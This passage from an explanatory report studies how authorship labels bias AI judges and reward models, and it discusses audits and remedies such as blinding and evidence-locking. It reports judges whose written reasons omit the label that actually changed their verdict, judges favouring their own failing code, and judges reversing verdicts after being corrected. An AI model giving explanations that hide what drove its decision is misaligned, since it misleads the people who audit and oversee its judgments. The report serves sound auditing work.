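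They also created pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of five features, including length, jargon and vagueness. On average, more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A reward model can favour something that people mildly dislike, so an auditor can't infer from tests of human raters how an attribution label affects the model's scores.

Kumar and colleagues provide the best evidence that such preferences come from the preference data. The language models they started with differed in which identities they favoured, but after training on Reddit data, the reward models built from them favoured largely the same ones. The study doesn't identify what in the data caused this.

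A reward model can learn a skew that appears in only a small share of its training pairs. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, it was enough for 5% of the pairs to favour answers containing a particular word. Training two language models with a reward model that had learned this skew also made them use the word more often.

An experiment could test the missing steps directly. Researchers would assign human and AI labels at random to pairs of answers. Two groups of raters would compare the same pairs, but only one group would see the labels. The researchers would then train one reward model on each group's choices, keeping the labels in the training text for both, and audit both models.

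If only the reward model trained on the first group's choices favoured human labels, that preference would come from the raters' bias. The strangeness of the labels couldn't explain the difference, because both training sets would contain the same labels equally often. If both reward models favoured human labels equally, the preference would probably come from the underlying language model's pretraining text.

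## Checking a judge's stated reasons and reducing the effect

Unlike a scalar reward model, an AI judge can explain its verdicts, but its explanations hardly ever mention the label that changed the verdict. A company therefore can't catch a double standard by reading them.

### Explanations that leave out the label

Marioriyad and colleagues showed this in *The Silent Judge* (2025). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. Below each pair, the prompt gave a source for each text, such as "a human author", "a human expert in the field", "a large language model (LLM)" or "an unknown source". The judge picked the better text and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again.

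The table shows how many percentage points more often GPT-4o chose a text when it carried the first of the two labels:

| Labels | Everyday questions | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, unknown | 18 | not tested |
| Human, unknown | 7 | 14 |
| Human, language model | 4 | 16 |
| Language model, unknown | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The ranking of human above language model is the best supported, since Gemini also preferred the human label, by 22 points for stories. The evidence for ranking experts first is weaker, because no judge compared an expert's text directly with an ordinary human's, and only GPT-4o saw the expert label, on one set of questions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a later study of a different cue, found a similar pattern. It gave AI judges a claim about what the verdict should be,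 and the claim swayed them most when it came from a domain expert and least when it came from an earlier AI judge.

Marioriyad and colleagues used a cue acknowledgment rate to measure how open the judges were about the labels. A cue is extra information such as an authorship label.

cue acknowledgment rate = explanations that mention the cue ÷ all explanations

In the 2025 experiment the rate was exactly zero. The judges put their choices down to clarity, fluency or completeness. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), Marioriyad and colleagues repeated the test with six judges, with these results for stories labeled as human or language-model work:

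| Judge | Shift toward the human label | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 points | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 points | 0% |

Even a candid judge would score well below 100%, because many of its verdicts don't depend on the label. For Gemma, swapping the labels changed the verdict on at least 45 of 100 pairs. The label must have decided at least one verdict in each of those pairs, so a candid judge would have mentioned it in at least 45 of the 200 explanations, or 22.5%. About three of Gemma's explanations mentioned it. The measure would be better if it counted only the pairs whose verdict flips.

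The instructions may partly explain why the judge's explanations didn't mention authorship. They asked why the chosen response was better, and having a human author doesn't make a response better. The judge also had to give its choice before its reason, so it was already committed when it began to explain. But many judges in practical use follow similar instructions, and their explanations would mislead readers in the same way.

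Explanations can also raise false alarms. When the labels described the writers of everyday answers as Black or White, Qwen mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, yet swapping the labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Somebody checking Qwen's explanations would have investigated ethnicity, which had almost no effect, and missed the large effect of the human label on stories.

### Do the explanations change with the label?

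A label might influence a judge's explanation without being mentioned in it. Tapwal and colleagues tried to measure this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), using five small open models to judge 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

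The labels were "LLM" and "TradML", which meant older software that builds a summary from sentences in the source. The comparison was therefore between two kinds of machine. When a language model had written both summaries, one of the "true" labels was wrong. The experiment had blind, true, flipped and placebo conditions, and a reveal-after condition in which the judge gave a verdict under flipped labels and then saw the true ones.

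The researchers compared the explanations given with and without labels in cases where the verdict stayed the same. They turned each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how far apart the two were:

explanation drift = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

Cosine similarity runs from 1 for the same meaning to −1 for opposite directions. The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 requires a similarity of about −0.5 or lower. Two explanations for the same verdict on the same summaries are unlikely to differ that much, so the figure may be something else, such as the share of explanations that changed.

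A second measure scores an explanation 1 if it is closer to a description of the label that is supposed to win, and 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label. The judges' explanations averaged between roughly 0 and 0.43. Explanations that ignored the labels might score about 0.5, but the researchers give no score for unlabeled explanations. Neither measure is good evidence that the explanations followed the labels. An auditor using either measure should first check how much explanations change when the prompt changes trivially.

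### Removing the label, or scoring first

Removing the label is the most widely applicable remedy, because evaluators can't react to information they don't have. It works for people as well as models. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, readers who saw no label were much better at telling sound comments from fallacious ones than readers who saw the human label.

The label has to be removed from everywhere the judge might find it. Popov suggests scrambling all metadata before the judge sees a file. Acknowledgments, a detector's report and earlier reviewers' comments can also reveal the author. Burying such information isn't enough. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a claim about the verdict still had about half its usual effect when the researchers put it in the middle of the record the judge was inspecting.

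Attributions also have to be removed from every submission. Popov's judges often gave a file with a neutral name lower marks than the same file with a person's or a model's name in it. A program that cleaned some files and missed others could therefore create a new gap between their marks.

*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of Germani and Spitale's experiment, advises users to run each question twice, with and without the source. This is an easy way to notice a label effect. If the source is irrelevant, the mark given without it should be the one that counts.

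Sometimes the evaluator who scores the work also has to learn who wrote it, for example to check that the author followed a disclosure rule. The evaluator can score the work before seeing the label, but this works only if the score is final. In Tapwal and colleagues' reveal-after condition, judges with ordinary instructions changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts after seeing the true labels.

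The labels can't have caused all those changes. Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B each chose the same summary in all 1,000 pairs whether the labels were true or flipped, yet they reversed 76% and 82% of their verdicts after the reveal. Being corrected seems to have been enough to make them reverse a verdict. Whatever the cause, a marking system should store the first score and record any later change separately, with a reason. The gap between the two entries shows how much the label is affecting real decisions.

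### Fixed criteria and cited passages

If the label has to stay in view, the next option is to restrict how the evaluator reaches a score. Tapwal and colleagues compared three sets of instructions. The first asked only for the better summary. The second told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes on those four criteria with quoted passages, then locked the notes and had the judge score from them alone. Averaged over the five judges, they picked the first summary this often:

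| Instructions | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better one | 51% | 92% | 86% | 76% |
| Use four criteria | 14% | 79% | 78% | 58% |
| Lock the evidence first | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Criteria alone did little to reduce the effect of labels. They led the judges to call about three quarters of the unlabeled pairs ties, as the human checkers had, but the judges picked a winner in most of those pairs once they were labeled.

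With the first two sets of instructions, flipping the labels barely changed which summary won, and even the meaningless badges had a large effect, so the judges were not simply favouring "LLM" over "TradML". The researchers report randomizing the order of the summaries, but a preference for one position, strengthened by any kind of label, would best explain the pattern.

Locking the evidence nearly removed the effect and cut the changes after the reveal to between 5% and 22%. This is the most promising result for any remedy that leaves the label in place, but it calls for caution. The judges declared a tie in about 89% of pairs. That was right for paraphrases, but a judge that called every pair a tie would look just as steady, and the researchers don't report how well judges recognize a clearly better summary under each set of instructions. The study also covers only pairs of summaries and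 gives no confidence intervals.

Other experiments also found that giving judges criteria does not remove the effect. Chae and colleagues gave their ten judges written descriptions of what the lowest and highest marks meant on each criterion, and the "own" and "other" labels still changed the marks by 0.43 points out of 7.

A criterion with a definite answer helps only if the judge checks it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, judges decided whether code would pass tests whose results the researchers already knew. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to judge that it passed if GPT-5 had written the code itself. The code carried no labels, so this is self-preference rather than a label effect, but a judge can misapply an objective test in either case.

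Cited passages make a judge's notes easier to check than criteria alone do. A simple program can confirm that each quotation appears in the text, and a person can check whether it supports the note. An auditor can also compare the notes written under each label to see whether the judge looked for faults more thoroughly under one of them.

### Why a panel keeps a bias that its members share

Combining several judges is a popular way to reduce errors, and it works well when each judge makes different ones. They often don't. With *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

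effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between judges in a panel of ten, built from five open models with two prompts each, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 are three of the strongest judges, each from a different company, but their correlation was 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors tended to coincide.

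*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.2 independent ones at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

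These correlations describe errors of every kind. A label bias that all the judges share is worse, because adding judges doesn't reduce it at all:

average score = quality + shared bias + average of individual biases + average noise

Averaging the marks of a larger panel of judges shrinks the noise toward zero and may partly cancel individual biases, but it doesn't reduce a bias the judges share. In Popov's second study, AI filenames lowered the three judges' marks by 0.111, 0.120 and 0.127 points compared with human names. The average penalty is 0.119, which is no improvement on using GPT-6.1 Sol alone. Averaging could still reduce document-specific effects if the judges react differently to the same text.

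Majority voting can amplify a bias that judges share. Suppose two texts are equally good, and each judge picks the one labeled "human" 60% of the time. A panel of nine judges voting independently will pick that text 73% of the time. The same effect makes a panel more reliable than a single judge when each judge leans toward the right answer.

Panels are more useful against self-preference, because each judge favours a different author. If one judge in five adds half a point to its own work, the panel's average for that work rises by only a tenth of a point. In the rubric experiments, a committee drawn from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

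### What blinding can't do

The style of a text can still hint at who wrote it after the label is removed. Popov points out that watermarks, favourite words and prose rhythm are harder to remove than a filename. People are usually poor at guessing from such clues whether an AI wrote a text, but an AI judge can be better at recognizing its own work.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the style of a judge's own answers. They had five judges compare their answers to questions about long texts with a rival's, and looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Replacing just two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize it and less likely to choose it. In a check of 500 examples, human raters found the altered answers as good as the originals.

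Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This increased recognition and self-preference. They suggest that, with no difference in style left, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. Rewriting can't hide which answer the judge agrees with unless it changes what the answer says.

Blinding can also expose another bias. If a judge likes AI prose but penalizes the AI label, the two biases may roughly cancel, and removing the label leaves only the preference for AI prose. In some tasks, such as judging the sincerity of a condolence letter, the source is relevant and the evaluator should see it.

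The law may require disclosure, as Article 50 of the EU AI Act does for some AI content, but a disclosure can be withheld from evaluators and still shown to readers. A journal can remove the statement on AI use from the reviewers' copy, have an editor check it separately, and print it with the published paper. Readers then learn how the author used AI, and authors don't risk a lower score for disclosing it.

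This separation is harder when the evaluator is also the audience. The label on a social network's news post is there to inform the people who read and rate it, so the platform can't hide it from them. It can still keep their ratings out of decisions where authorship is supposed to be irrelevant.

### What to report

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, set out 45 questions for anyone using an AI judge, covering the purpose of the evaluation, the criteria, the model, the prompt and the possible harms. They don't ask specifically what the judge learns about a text's author. A report on an authorship audit should include at least:

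- the question the evaluators answered, and why authorship is irrelevant to it
- the exact wording and position of every label, including the placebo
- the number of texts, who really wrote them, and the number of raters or judges
- for AI judges, the model version, dates, settings, full prompt and route of access
- the main comparison chosen in advance, and everyone or everything excluded
- the average label effect, with a margin of error that allows for differences between texts and raters
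- the variation in the effect from text to text, and the number of decisions it changed
- the label effect before and after any remedy

A remedy counts as effective only if a repeated audit of the whole process shows a smaller effect. If the remedy is a program that removes labels, the auditor should submit labeled files at the start, as an author would, and compare the final scores. Giving unlabeled files directly to the judge would not show whether the program misses any labels.

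The reduction in the label effect needs its own margin of error. Suppose an AI label lowers scores by 0.4 points before the remedy and 0.2 points after it, each with a standard error of 0.13. If the two audits are independent, the 0.2-point reduction has a standard error of 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance. Using the same texts in both audits usually makes the comparison more precise. The texts should include some clearly good ones and some clearly flawed ones, because a remedy that led the judge to give every text a 6 would also remove the label effect.
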